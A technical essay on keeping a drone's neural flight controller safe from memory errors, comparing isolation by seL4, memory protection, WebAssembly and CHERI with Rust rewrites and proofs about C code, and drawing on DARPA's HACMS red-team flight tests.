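A drone's firmware contains too many parsers and drivers for a team to prove that each one stays within its own memory. Isolation instead uses hardware or a kernel to stop one component from accessing another's memory. PX4's radio parser could still overflow its 64-byte buffer, but the extra bytes would land in the parser's own memory, or the processor would block the write.

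Isolation restores the premise on which a safety proof depends. The proof for the crosswind car treats the controller as a fixed function. In a flat build of PX4, where all code shares one address space, the controller stays fixed only if every driver and parser on the chip is free of harmful memory errors. With isolation, it stays fixed if the boundary works and the code on the controller's side is correct, even if the code on the other side has undiscovered memory errors.

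### What enforces the boundary

The methods differ mainly in how much has to work correctly for the boundary to hold.

| Method | What enforces the boundary | What must be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Separate processors | Each chip has its own memory | The code that reads messages from the link between them |
| Memory protection unit | The chip checks each access against a few address ranges | The kernel that sets the ranges, and all code that shares a range |
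| Processes on Linux | The chip translates addresses through tables that the kernel controls | About 20 million lines of kernel code |
| Proved microkernel (seL4) | The same kind of tables, under a much smaller kernel | The hardware, the unproved parts of the kernel and the system's configuration |
| WebAssembly sandbox | Checks that a compiler builds into the program | The compiler, the runtime and the functions they offer to the program |

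If the controller has its own processor, a stray write on another processor can't change its RAM. But the two processors usually exchange messages, and the one receiving them needs a parser, which may share an address space with the controller. *HACMS*, a case study by DARPA, the US military's research agency, describes how attackers hired to test an unmanned helicopter broke into its computer system and then easily reached the separate flight-control computer.

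Memory protection units suit microcontrollers that are too small for virtual memory. They typically support only eight or sixteen address ranges, so a team can't give every driver its own range. An operating system may also use them sparingly. For example, NuttX's protected build separates the kernel from the applications but not the applications from each other.

Linux keeps processes apart well in everyday use, but its drivers, file systems and network code all run with full access to the hardware, so one exploitable error in any of them can let an attacker bypass that separation. In *The seL4 Microkernel*, Heiser (2020) estimates that the Linux kernel contains tens of thousands of bugs. Heiser also cites a study of known critical Linux compromises by his own group, which developed seL4. The group found that a microkernel design would have eliminated 29 percent of them and made another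 55 percent less than critical.

### Sandboxes that rely on a compiler

WebAssembly is an instruction format, first developed for web browsers, that programmers can compile C and C++ to. A WebAssembly program normally has one block of memory, numbered from 0, and cannot read or write outside it. When the runtime translates the program to machine code, it adds the block's real starting address to every address in the program and makes sure the result stays inside the block. If the block is 65,536 bytes long, a write to address 70,000 stops the program. The checks can be ordinary instructions, so they work even on a chip without memory protection hardware.

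Memory inside the sandbox's memory block is as unprotected as before, so an overflow can still run from one array into the next. The block also has no read-only part, and the runtime copies a program's constants into it at the start. Sandboxing PX4's neural module together with its interpreter would therefore move the 3,236 weights from flash, where a stray write can't change them, to memory where it can. It makes more sense to sandbox the radio parser and leave the controller outside.

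The compiler is part of the trusted base because it inserts the checks. If it wrongly removes a check as unnecessary, the program can reach the rest of memory. These compilers are large, and the common ones have no complete proof of correctness. The same concern applies to safe languages. Zhao, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* that Rust's compiler has turned type-checked, memory-safe code into unsafe machine code.

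A sandboxed parser also needs a way to pass on its results, usually a function that the surrounding program provides. The parser calls it with an address and a length, and the surrounding program has to check that the memory range they describe lies within the block. Without that check, the parser could cause trusted code to make the stray write.

### What the proofs about seL4 establish

seL4 is a microkernel, an operating system kernel reduced to the code that must have full access to the hardware. It has about 10,000 lines. Drivers, file systems and network code run outside it as ordinary programs, each in its own compartment, and a compartment can also hold a virtual machine with a complete Linux system.

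Programs on seL4 act through capabilities. A capability is a token, kept by the kernel, that combines a reference to an object with certain rights, such as the right to read a piece of memory or to send a message. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by seL4's developers, describes three theorems that matter here:

- Functional correctness: the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows. This rules out buffer overflows in the kernel itself.
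- Authority confinement: no component ever gains more rights than the system's access policy gives it.
- Integrity: whatever a component does, it cannot modify data that the policy doesn't allow it to modify.

If the radio parser's only right over the controller is to send it messages, the parser can change at most its own memory, the controller's message buffer, and whether the controller is waiting or running. It cannot change the weights or the pointers to them. Integrity holds for any program in the parser's compartment, including one that an attacker wrote, just as the second half of the crosswind proof holds for any function that meets ψ.

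The theorem requires a suitable policy. If a developer gives the parser write access to the controller's memory, seL4 will allow the writes. A system the size of a drone's mission computer has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, so developers describe the compartments in a short file and let a tool such as Microkit generate the rest. Microkit's file lists each region of memory and the compartments that may use it, and a compartment can't reach a region that the file doesn't assign to it.

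This makes it much easier to list the code that can overwrite the controller. On a flat build, that list includes all the code. With Microkit, an engineer can see from the file which compartments have write access to the controller's memory. However, the evidence that the running system matches the file is weaker than the kernel proofs. Heiser writes in the January 2025 edition of his introduction that the proofs about Microkit were incomplete and based on an older version.

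### Hardware, devices and unproved configurations

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong. The proofs assume that the hardware works correctly, along with about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm, the code that manages caches and address translation, and about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel. They don't cover cosmic rays or faulty memory chips.

seL4's proofs assume that devices using direct memory access are absent or well behaved. For a vehicle, this assumption probably needs the most work. QNX's *Isolation of DMA devices* explains that the hardware that confines programs can't control these devices. A faulty driver in its own compartment could thus give a network card the address of the controller's weights, and the card would overwrite them even though no program had accessed memory outside its compartment.

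Many larger chips have an IOMMU, a unit that restricts which memory a device can reach. But according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, none of seL4's proofs covers it, so a team that uses one has to trust the unit and the code that sets it up. Another option is to prove the driver correct. Zhao and colleagues did this for an Ethernet card, in a small language they designed for the purpose. A team member who had never verified a program before did the work in about three person-months.

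The proofs also apply only to particular builds of the kernel. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that downloading seL4 doesn't give anyone a verified kernel. The table lists the main configurations, excluding those with the newer real-time extensions. "Virtual machines" means that the proved configuration includes support for them.

| Processor and board | Virtual machines | What is proved |
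|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, Sabre Lite | No | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality, machine code, system start-up above the kernel |
| 32-bit Arm, Tegra TK1 | Yes | Functional correctness |
| 64-bit Arm, Jetson TX2 | Yes | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality |
| 64-bit RISC-V, HiFive | No | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality |
| 64-bit Intel | No | Functional correctness |

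Confidentiality means that a component can't read data without permission, which protects keys. The 64-bit Arm entry became complete only in 2026, as *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* announced. Barry (2026) explains that completing it required new proof techniques, because the contents of a virtual processor can stay in physical registers when the kernel switches to other code. The 64-bit Arm configuration is now the one to look for in a drone that runs Linux in a virtual machine.

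Where there is no machine-code proof, the C compiler remains part of the trusted computing base. Heiser (2026) describes the compiler his team uses as hundreds of thousands of lines long and probably buggy. Multicore systems are not yet fully verified, and the seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules that work to finish in the third quarter of 2028.

According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in seL4's proved code since the first proof in 2009. Over the same period, developers found defects in unproved configurations, including multicore builds and Intel's virtual machine support, and small defects in the start-up code and other unproved parts.

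### The HACMS quadcopter

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tested isolation on two aircraft from 2012 to 2017. Both used conventional flight controllers rather than neural networks, but the kernel enforces the same boundary around either kind. A red team of professional attackers examined each aircraft before and after the researchers rebuilt its software. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the team received all the design documents, source code and binaries.

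The first aircraft was a modified commercial quadcopter. The Red Team attacked it in its original state, hijacking its unencrypted radio link and flooding it with messages. The researchers then rewrote its software, largely in Ivory, a language designed to rule out memory errors. One computer flew the drone, while a second, the mission computer, ran seL4 and handled the radio, the encryption keys and the camera.

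The camera software was ordinary Linux code with an insecure Wi-Fi connection, so the researchers confined it to a virtual machine. It could send the rest of the system only the outlines of objects it had detected.

Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the project's final report, describes a flight demonstration in April 2017. Attackers used Wi-Fi to enter the virtual machine on an insecure version of the drone. A flaw let them reach memory outside the virtual machine, where they found the encryption keys and replaced them with their own. The ground station lost contact, its video feed showed a skull, and the attackers landed the drone in "hostile territory".

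On the rebuilt version, the same attackers saw only blank memory outside the virtual machine. They then started a fork bomb, a program that keeps copying itself until it uses up the machine's resources. Linux crashed and the camera stopped, but telemetry and commands from the ground station kept working. The operator restarted the virtual machine over the secure link, and the camera software was back within seconds.

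### The Little Bird helicopter

Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird is a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. In its original state, its mission computer ran 87,000 lines of C++ as one program on Linux. The Red Team compromised that version within an hour through configuration and memory errors in third-party components.

Boeing's engineers first moved that program into a virtual machine on seL4, then divided it. They rewrote the part that handles routes and communicates with the flight computer in Ivory. They left the camera software and the data recorder unchanged, each in its own Linux virtual machine. New components authenticated the ground station, checked which commands it was allowed to send, and enforced a geofence, a boundary the helicopter must not cross.

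DARPA gave the Red Team six weeks to break into the rebuilt system. When the team failed, DARPA gave it access to the camera's partition, with full administrator rights according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. The team still couldn't break out of the partition.

The final demonstration took place on 9 February 2017 in Arizona, with a safety pilot on board who could override the computers. It included two attacks:

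- A maintenance device with a virus. The Red Team programmed a tiny computer to pose as a keyboard when someone plugged it into the data recorder's USB socket. On the original software, the virus spread from the recorder and repeatedly ordered the camera to fold away. On the rebuilt software, it stayed in the recorder's partition, and neither the camera nor the flight was affected.
- A dishonest camera. The helicopter has a mode in which it circles the point that its camera is looking at. Boeing altered the camera software to report a point outside the geofence, as if a supplier had tampered with it. The geofence component noticed that the helicopter was about to cross the boundary and ordered it to hover.

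Isolation stopped only the first attack. In the second, the camera software sent a false but permitted message over a permitted channel. A small check on the helicopter's position and speed kept it inside the boundary.

The Red Team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft. Cofer and colleagues quote the team's final report, which described the vehicles as resilient against "most forms of attack". This is unusually good evidence for isolation, because the attackers had the source code and started from inside the system. But the evidence comes from a few weeks of attempts and a handful of attacks in flight, and the researchers who built the system wrote most of the accounts.

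The technical record doesn't support DARPA's stronger claim that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to remain in their partition. The quadcopter ran virtual machines on a Tegra TK1, and the seL4 Foundation still lists no integrity proof for that configuration. The helicopter ran them on an Intel processor, for which the Foundation lists no proof of any kind that covers virtual machines. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* also describes the link between the kernel theorems and the security of the whole aircraft as informal.

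The helicopter's flight computer kept an unproved commercial operating system, and its innermost control loop remained in C. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because all outside contact went through the mission computer. A small drone could use the same arrangement. The neural PX4 drone's Cortex-M7 lacks the address translation that seL4 needs, but a larger processor running seL4 could sit between the Cortex-M7 and the radio.

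### Unmodified mission software on seL4

Rewriting most of an aircraft's software is expensive, so later work has tried to add seL4 without changing the application. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) describes a test with RapidEdge, a Collins Aerospace product that lets several drones carry out a mission together. The team ran the software unmodified in a Linux virtual machine on seL4, with a single interface to the outside. The system completed a surveillance mission with several drones and flew as it had in an earlier flight demonstration.

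This was a hardware-in-the-loop simulation, in which a real computer controls a simulated aircraft. RapidEdge needs more than one processor core, and seL4's multicore support was still in development, so the team ran one virtual machine on seL4 and simulated the other parts.

The test shows that existing software can run on seL4 with little effort, but collision avoidance, mission planning and the link to the autopilot still share one virtual machine, so an overflow in one can corrupt the others. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes putting the existing software in a single virtual machine as the first step of the Little Bird's conversion, and notes that this step adds no security or reliability by itself. The benefit comes from dividing the software afterwards. Cofer lists firewalls, a behaviour monitor and a separate virtual machine for new functions as next steps.

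### Harmful commands that are well formed

The HACMS researchers deliberately treated every command from an authorised user as legitimate, including one that would crash the aircraft. An attacker who takes over the ground station can therefore do great damage without a single memory error. Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, study three kinds of harmful but well-formed MAVLink command:

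- Settings that are safe separately but not together. PX4 lets a ground station raise the maximum pitch rate to 1,800 degrees per second. Earlier research had shown that 221 was enough to cause a crash when two other pitch settings were high.
- Commands at the wrong moment. ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, opened the parachute while the drone was climbing, although its own documentation rules this out.
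- Uploads with the wrong number of waypoints. In one reported incident, a drone kept the extra waypoints and later followed parts of an old mission.

DATUM, a monitor that some of the same researchers had developed earlier, checks each command against such rules before the autopilot receives it. But it protects the drone only if every command goes through it, and an attacker who takes over the drone's network software can send commands straight to the autopilot. seL4 prevents that bypass but can't detect harmful commands, so Amorim and colleagues combined it with DATUM.

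Their design runs two virtual machines on seL4. The first contains the network drivers, decodes each MAVLink message and writes it to a shared buffer. The second contains DATUM, the autopilot and a small program that reads the buffer. DATUM decides whether each command may continue. An attacker who controls everything in the first machine still has to get each command past DATUM.

The experiment ran entirely in simulation, on an emulated Arm computer, with 5,000 to 10,000 messages in each configuration. The table gives the average message delay and the memory used.

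| Configuration | ArduPilot | PX4 |
|---|---|---|
| Linux only | 3.4 ms, 39 MB | 1.0 ms, 90 MB |
| With seL4 | 3.8 ms, 71 MB | 6.7 ms, 121 MB |
| With seL4 and DATUM | 4.1 ms, 85 MB | 6.9 ms, 135 MB |

DATUM itself adds about 0.25 ms. Only PX4's increase, from 1.0 to 6.7 ms, is clearly larger than the measurement error. Amorim and colleagues attribute most of the added time to the shared buffer, because the programs on either side check it constantly instead of waiting for a signal. They found that the drone remained controllable and expect similar results on real hardware.

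The researchers tested the monitor, DATUM, by sending it the messages, and it detected all three kinds of attack. They rely on seL4's proofs for the boundary, although they built the system with Microkit, whose own proofs are incomplete. DATUM also shares a virtual machine with the autopilot, so a memory error in the autopilot, or in the Linux system beneath both, could disable DATUM.

The rules need as much care as the code because they belong to the trusted base. For the pitch problem, the paper gives an example formula that limits the maximum pitch rate to a product of three other settings, each with an adjustable weight. One of those settings is 0 by default in PX4, so the formula, taken literally, would reject every positive pitch rate. With positive weights, it would also allow faster rotation as the other settings rise, which is when the crash occurred. A team that adopts such a monitor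 should prove or at least test its rules against the vehicle's physics.

### What belongs in the controller's compartment

The boundary has to enclose every value the safety proof relies on between the sensor and the motor, not just the network's weights. The motor driver should also accept commands from only one source, but on PX4 any module can publish them.

Where the inference runtime goes depends on the kind of proof. If safety rests on a proof about the network, the runtime has to be inside the boundary, and the team has to trust every memory access it makes. If a proved monitor checks each command, the runtime can go outside, because the monitor's proof covers any command as long as nothing else writes to the monitor's memory. That suits a large C++ runtime much better. For a drone with a neural controller, the layout could look like this:

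| Compartment | Contents | What it may write outside itself |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Motion sensor drivers, monitor, fallback controller, motor driver | Motor commands, and readings for the other compartments |
| Network | Inference runtime and weights | One buffer for proposed motor commands |
| Radio | Radio driver, message parser, signature check | One buffer for targets |
| Payload | Camera and logging | One buffer for video and diagnostic data |

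If an overflow in the runtime now damages a weight, the monitor detects the resulting bad command and switches to the fallback. If the radio parser crashes, targets stop arriving, and the control compartment continues with whatever behavior the proof allows for a lost link.

Each crossing between isolated components takes time. PX4's network runs every 1.5 milliseconds, so a delay like the 6.9 milliseconds Amorim and colleagues measured would make its readings more than four cycles old. Native components don't need the slow exchange between two Linux systems, but a team should still measure the delay before splitting a fast control loop between components.

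### Checking what arrives in a shared buffer

A shared buffer is the only place where untrusted code can still write while the controller's side is reading. For example, the monitor's compartment might read a message's length as 40 bytes and confirm that it fits in its 64-byte buffer. If the radio compartment changes the length to 70 before the monitor copies the message, the copy overflows the buffer even though the check was correct. The monitor can prevent this by copying a fixed number of bytes into private memory, checking that copy, and never reading the shared one again.

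Isolation is easier when messages have a fixed size and contain no pointers or lengths. Four motor commands need four numbers, and the receiver can check that each is a real number within its permitted range. A counter or timestamp shows whether the message is new. The sender should be able to write only to the message buffer, and replies should go through a separate buffer.

The receiver should also never wait for untrusted code. Rockwell Collins points out that a component that calls a function in another compartment can hang if a compromised program there never returns. The HACMS team put a small intermediary between the two that queues messages and sends notifications without waiting for an answer. The team's tools generated a correctness proof for each queue.

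### Why timing needs separate work

A controller whose memory is fully protected can still miss its deadline because other code is using the processor. seL4's integrity and availability theorems don't cover this. In one HACMS test, a communication driver failed to clear an interrupt, a signal from a device that needs attention. The signal kept returning, which delayed other tasks until the quadcopter's software failed. The fault appeared only under heavy load and took at least a person-month to find and fix. In another case, a driver's clock ran 33 percent slow.

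seL4's real-time extensions, called MCS, give each task a budget of processor time. PX4's neural control loop takes about 138 of every 1,538 microseconds, so a team could reserve 200 for it and limit the logging code to what remains. The seL4 Foundation reports a functional correctness proof for this version on RISC-V. A team also needs an upper limit on how long each kernel operation can take. Trustworthy Systems' *Guaranteeing timeliness of MCS on seL4* describes how to calculate these limits from the machine code and a model of the processor.

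Compartments can also affect each other through the cache, a small, fast memory shared by programs on the same processor. If the camera software fills the cache, the controller has to fetch its weights from slower memory. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) describes work on a proof that the kernel prevents such effects. The proof was still in progress in June 2026. Until it is finished, the time reserved for the controller should be long enough for its slowest run with none of its data in the cache.

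### Why inputs can still be false

An isolation boundary protects a sensor reading only after the reading has crossed it. In its test flights, the neural PX4 drone received its position through a second computer. Isolating PX4's network with seL4 would not protect the position from errors in that computer, so the safety proof's limit on sensor error would depend on software outside the boundary.

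Range checks don't catch a false reading that looks plausible. The Little Bird's geofence worked because it used the helicopter's own navigation data, which the camera software couldn't change. A drone with a neural controller needs a similar independent measurement inside the control compartment, such as a distance sensor whose driver the radio and camera software cannot access. It also needs a safe action to take when that measurement disagrees with the reading being checked.

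## Removing memory errors from the code that remains

An isolation boundary separates the radio parser from the controller, but it does not prevent memory errors in code on the controller's side, such as the drivers, the monitor and, in some designs, the inference runtime. A stray write in any of these can change the others' data.

A team can rewrite this code in a language that rules out memory errors, prove that the existing C has none, or run it on a processor that checks every access. In the table, the last option is represented by CHERI, the best-developed processor design of this kind.

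| Method | What happens at a bad access in flight | What the team must trust | Other C code in the compartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in Rust | A check fails and the program stops | The compiler, unsafe blocks and linked C code | Can still overwrite the Rust code's data |
| Proof about the C code | No bad access occurs | The proof tool, the compiler and the proof's assumptions | Can still overwrite the proved code's data |
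| CHERI | The processor raises an exception | The processor and the software that sets the bounds | Subject to the same checks |

### How Rust prevents memory errors

An array in Rust carries its length, and the program compares each index with that length before it uses the memory. To copy a 70-byte message into a 64-byte buffer, a Rust parser would try to select the first 70 bytes of the buffer. The check would fail, and the program would stop, or "panic", before copying anything. Each check takes one comparison, and the compiler omits it when it can determine the result in advance. A loop over the 64 neurons of a fixed layer usually needs no checks in flight.

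Rust's ownership rules address the use of memory that a program has already released, which bounds checks don't catch. Every value has one owner, and the program releases the value's memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value through a reference, but the compiler rejects any program in which a reference might outlive the value. At any one time, it allows either one reference that can change the value or any number that can only read it. The compiler would reject an ordinary Rust version of the earlier function that kept the address of a released buffer and later wrote a timestamp over the weights.

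A complete autopilot written in Rust can run on small hardware. *Veloxity* (2026) describes one modelled on ROSflight, a deliberately small C and C++ autopilot for research. The Rust autopilot has flown on a Pixracer Pro, a flight controller with the same type of processor core as the neural PX4 drone. Its scheduler gives motion sensing and control priority over other work. PX4 is much larger, so rewriting all of it would take much more work.

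### Where Rust can still corrupt memory

A compiler cannot check some operations, such as writing to a device's control registers or telling a sensor where to put its data. Rust permits them only in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer is responsible for the pointers. A wrong address in such a block can damage memory anywhere in the compartment, including data that belongs to safe code.

Calls to C functions can also allow memory errors, because the Rust compiler can't check the code inside them. Google's *Bringing Rust to the Pixel Baseband* (2026) describes a partial rewrite of a phone modem's firmware, in which Google replaced only the parser for DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. The Rust code parses each reply and then calls existing C functions to store the results. It also gets its memory from the modem's existing allocator through a C interface.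 An attacker can no longer exploit a missing length check in the Rust parser, but an error in those C functions is as dangerous as before.

The new parser added 371 KB, of which 350 KB was a general-purpose library and its dependencies. The full 371 KB would take up about 18 percent of the flash on the neural PX4 drone. Linking the two languages also accidentally replaced the modem's versions of two basic memory functions with Rust's slower ones, which hurt speed and power use until Google found the cause. In a controller, a slowdown like that could break the proof's timing assumption.

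Other memory-safe languages depend on a larger runtime. Java's most common runtime, for instance, is a large C++ program that finds and releases unused memory while the user's program runs, which can delay a command. A proof about the source code doesn't cover such a runtime, and testers have found a buffer overflow in Lean's.

### What Google's Android figures show

The best evidence on how much Rust helps comes from Android. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory errors fell below 20 percent of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025. Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's 5 million or so lines of Rust, and had found it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++.

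At these rates, 20,000 lines of controller code would contain about 20 such vulnerabilities in C or C++ and 0.004 in Rust, but I wouldn't use those numbers in a safety argument.

The Rust rate is based on a single event, so the true rate could be several times higher, but it would still be far below the C and C++ rate. The C and C++ rate is historical and covers code that attackers and researchers have searched for many years. Both rates include only vulnerabilities that somebody found, but any memory error can break a safety proof, even if nobody has found it.

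About 4 percent of Android's Rust is in unsafe blocks, and a flight controller's firmware probably has a larger share because it is full of device drivers. The one potential vulnerability, a buffer overflow in an image library called CrabbyAVIF, caused a crash instead of silent corruption because Android's memory allocator puts inaccessible pages around large blocks. The neural PX4 drone's chip has no memory management unit to provide such pages. Android's figures are a good reason to write new parsers and drivers in Rust, but they can't show that a particular controller is free of memory errors.

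### Proving that C code stays in bounds

A proof can establish this for existing C. Take the loop that computes one neuron in the first layer of PX4's network:

sum = bias; for i from 0 to n − 1, add w[i] · x[i] to sum.

The proof must show that w and x each have room for n numbers and that i stays between 0 and n − 1. The loop itself keeps i in that range. Whether w and x are large enough depends on the calling code, so the proof must also cover the caller, and then the caller's caller.

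How hard the proof is depends on where n comes from. If a compiler has turned the network into C code, n is the constant 15 and the arrays have fixed sizes. In TensorFlow Lite Micro, n comes from a record in the arena and w from a writable pointer, so the proof must show that these agree for every model the interpreter accepts. A team that wants such a proof should therefore generate code for its one network rather than verify the interpreter. The proof depends only on the sizes of the arrays, not the values of the weights, so it is much easier than proving what a network computes.

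Automatic tools can prove that some large programs have no memory errors. In 2003, the analyser Astrée proved that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of C, had no run-time errors such as out-of-bounds accesses. Astrée's developers had designed it for programs that never request memory while running and have no recursive functions. Controllers often meet both conditions anyway. On less regular code, such tools tend to raise many false alarms, and someone has to examine each one or write by hand the conditions the proof needs, as seL4's developers did for their kernel.

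A proof of memory safety adds no overhead in flight because it needs no run-time checks, which could fail. It also removes the main obstacle to using CompCert, the verified C compiler, whose guarantee excludes programs that overflow a buffer. But the proof covers only the analysed code. If an unproved driver in the same compartment overwrites w, the loop will read from the wrong address, and the proof's assumptions will no longer hold.

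### How a CHERI capability works

CHERI extends a processor's instructions so that every pointer can carry its own limits. Such a pointer is called a capability. On a 64-bit processor it takes up 128 bits, and Davis (2026), in *Bringing memory safety to BSD with CHERI*, describes its parts:

- The address, as in an ordinary pointer.
- The bounds, which give the lowest and highest address that the capability may reach.
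- The permissions, such as reading, writing or running code.
- A validity tag, a single bit that the hardware keeps outside the memory that programs can write to.

Suppose a parser's 64-byte buffer occupies addresses 1000 to 1063. The compiler gives the parser a capability with those bounds and permission to read and write. The parser copies the first 64 bytes of an oversized message into the buffer. When it tries to write the next byte to address 1064, the processor checks the address against the bounds and raises an exception because the address is outside them.

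Software can't get round this by making up a better capability, because a program can derive a new capability only from a valid one, and never with more rights (Edge, 2025, *CHERI with a Linux on top*). When the computer starts, the system holds one capability for all of memory and hands out narrower ones. If an ordinary write changes any part of a capability, the hardware clears its tag, and the next attempt to use it fails. In TensorFlow Lite Micro, a stray write over a pointer to the weights would therefore cause an exception when the pointer was next used, instead of letting the model run with the wrong weights.

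Some errors still get through. By default, the bounds usually surround a whole C structure, so an overflow from a message buffer into weights stored in the same structure passes the check. Stricter bounds for each field are possible but can require changes to the code. Software must also invalidate old capabilities to released memory before reusing it, unless the controller reserves all its memory at the start.

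Davis reports an unusually fair test of these protections, because the people who chose the errors didn't know about CHERI. The organisers of a US government competition in finding software flaws had planted 14 memory errors in nginx, a web server. One didn't apply to the operating system used in the CHERI test. CHERI mitigated the other 13, although three involving released memory did not trigger an immediate exception, and one of those still leaked some information. CHERI's own developers did the analysis, and results for a web server may not hold for an autopilot.

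CHERI seems to add little overhead. The chip designer Codasip built matching processors with and without it, and the CHERI version needed less than 5 percent more silicon and ran less than 5 percent slower, according to Edge. Most well-written C programs need little more than recompiling, but kernels and memory allocators need more work because they manipulate pointers in unusual ways. The larger obstacle for a drone is finding a suitable chip, since most CHERI hardware is still experimental.

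### PX4 and NuttX on CHERI

In *Flight To CHERI-UAV* (December 2025), Ferraro presented a port of PX4 and NuttX to CHERI. The port ran on CVA6-CHERI, an open-source processor design, which was loaded onto an FPGA, a chip that engineers can configure to behave like a new processor. This hardware was connected to a simulated drone.

Most of the system, including NuttX, ran in hybrid mode, in which ordinary pointers remain and only selected ones are capabilities. One compartment, which used capabilities for every pointer, held a work queue with four modules, for the barometer, the GPS, the magnetometer and an additional source of position. Another compartment held the code that sent MAVLink messages. A small manager created the capabilities, reserved memory for each compartment and started it. Code entered or left a compartment through short routines that switched from one set of capabilities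 to the other.

The preliminary overhead was below 1 percent on average, and below 3 percent when Ferraro considered operation at 40 Hz. PX4's neural network runs 650 times a second, about 16 times as often. If each compartment crossing adds a fixed overhead, isolating the network would add about 16 times as much overhead per second, so the 3 percent figure may not apply to PX4.

One part of the evaluation, apparently the exchange in which a sender waits for a reply or a timeout, was still under investigation. That matters for a controller, which can't wait indefinitely. A comparison with ordinary memory protection, an analysis of known PX4 flaws and tests on real hardware were also still to come. In the published design, the code that receives MAVLink messages seems to have stayed outside the compartments, although it is the part strangers can reach. The port is good evidence that CHERI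 can divide PX4 into compartments without making it unusably slow, but it doesn't yet show that the compartments protect a flight controller against attack.

### Leaks between CHERI compartments

Isolation between compartments is a separate guarantee from bounds on individual pointers, and it is harder to provide. Guzairov, Potanin and colleagues (2026), in *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux*, examined two operating systems on Morello, Arm's prototype CHERI processor. They assumed that an attacker already controlled one library in a program, for example through a compromised supplier, and tried to reach the rest of the program from that library.

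They succeeded on both systems without forging a capability. Trusted code had left valid capabilities where the malicious library could find them, in uncleared memory or in data that a system function returned. Each one could give access to others. In their demonstration, the library obtained a private key from the main program.

In CheriBSD, the more mature system, an experimental feature that gives each compartment its own stack (the memory for a function's temporary data) blocked one attack completely. Invalidating capabilities to released memory blocked another. Guzairov and colleagues also recommend clearing memory before reuse and locking the data that system functions return.

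The hardware still stopped accidental overflows, so these results don't weaken the case for using CHERI against them. But a team can't assume that a CHERI compartment will contain hostile code just because the processor works. PX4 normally links its modules into one firmware image, which prevents attacks through libraries loaded in flight, but leftover capabilities could occur there too.

### When the check itself stops the controller

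Rust and CHERI prevent corruption by stopping the code that would have caused it. Stopping is almost always the better outcome on a phone, but on a drone in flight it can be worse than the error. A write one byte past a buffer may land in unused memory, and an unprotected drone would then keep flying. With a check, the same write stops the program every time, so anyone who can trigger the write can reliably stop the program.

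The standard warning is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, which failed without a memory error. In the navigation software, a calculation that served no purpose after lift-off produced a number too large for its 16-bit destination, and the resulting exception shut down the navigation computer. The backup ran the same software and had already shut down for the same reason. The rocket veered off course and broke up.

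What should happen after a failed check depends on which code stopped:

- If a message parser stops, the system should discard the message and restart the parser while the controller keeps flying.
- If the inference runtime stops, a simpler fallback controller should take over. It should not share the code that failed.
- If the control compartment stops, something outside it has to act, such as a second processor or a watchdog, a hardware timer that resets the chip when the program stops responding.

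In a flat build of PX4, these cases tend to have the same result, because an unhandled exception in any module usually crashes the whole system.

*Glitch in the Sky* (2026) lists several emergency actions in PX4: hold position, return to the launch point, land, stop the motors, or end the flight by disabling all controllers and setting the outputs to fixed values, for example to open a parachute. Holding, returning and landing need a working controller and usually a position estimate. If the control code crashes, stopping the motors and ending the flight may be the only actions available, and stopping the motors in flight is rarely safe.

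Restarting is an option if it is fast enough. With its motors off, a drone falls about 5 cm in 0.1 seconds, 1.2 metres in 0.5 seconds and 4.9 metres in one second. In half a second, PX4's neural network would also miss 325 commands.

### Why a restart has to restore the right state

Even an instant restart can invalidate a safety proof. The crosswind car's controller uses the current reading, x0, and the previous one, x1. Suppose it restarts instantly between two steps but resets the stored x1 to 0. The simplest controller then returns −2·x0 instead of −2·x0 + x1, and the quantity that ψ limits becomes the size of the true previous reading. In normal operation that can reach 2, above the limit of 1.25.

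Substituting this command into the rules of the car gives

next position = wind shift − 2 × (current sensor error) − previous position.

The wind shift can be 1, the sensor term can add 0.5, and the previous position can be as low as −1.75. So the car can reach 3.25, which is off the road, even though the weights are intact and no command was late.

The team can keep the previous reading in memory that survives the restart, or have a separate monitor keep its own copy. The monitor would reject the bad command and send −2·x0 + x1 instead. More generally, the proof has to include restarts in its model of the system and show that the fallback keeps the vehicle in a state from which the normal controller can safely resume. It also has to bound how often restarts happen, because if the message that caused the crash arrives ten times a second, the controller may never resume.

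### Correct memory, wrong behaviour

A program without memory errors can still compute the wrong thing. If a programmer passes the crosswind controller its two readings in the wrong order, every access stays within bounds and every type is correct, but in the steady wind of 1, the car moves to 1, then 3, then 6. Rust would compile this program, and CHERI would run it without an exception. Neither would reject the harmful but well-formed commands that Amorim and colleagues studied.

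A wrong specification is harder to notice because the proof succeeds. If ψ allowed an error of 2.25 instead of 1.25, a solver would accept more networks, but the other half of the proof would fail and expose the mistake. If the team also assumed that the wind never shifts, both halves would pass and the real car could leave the road.

### Flipped bits in the weights

Memory can also change without any instruction writing to it. Radiation can flip a stored bit, and so can an attack called Rowhammer, in which a program reads nearby rows of a memory chip so rapidly that charge leaks from the cells between them. Neither Rust nor a proof about C code covers these changes. CHERI doesn't either, because it checks memory accesses and the flipped bit changes without being accessed.

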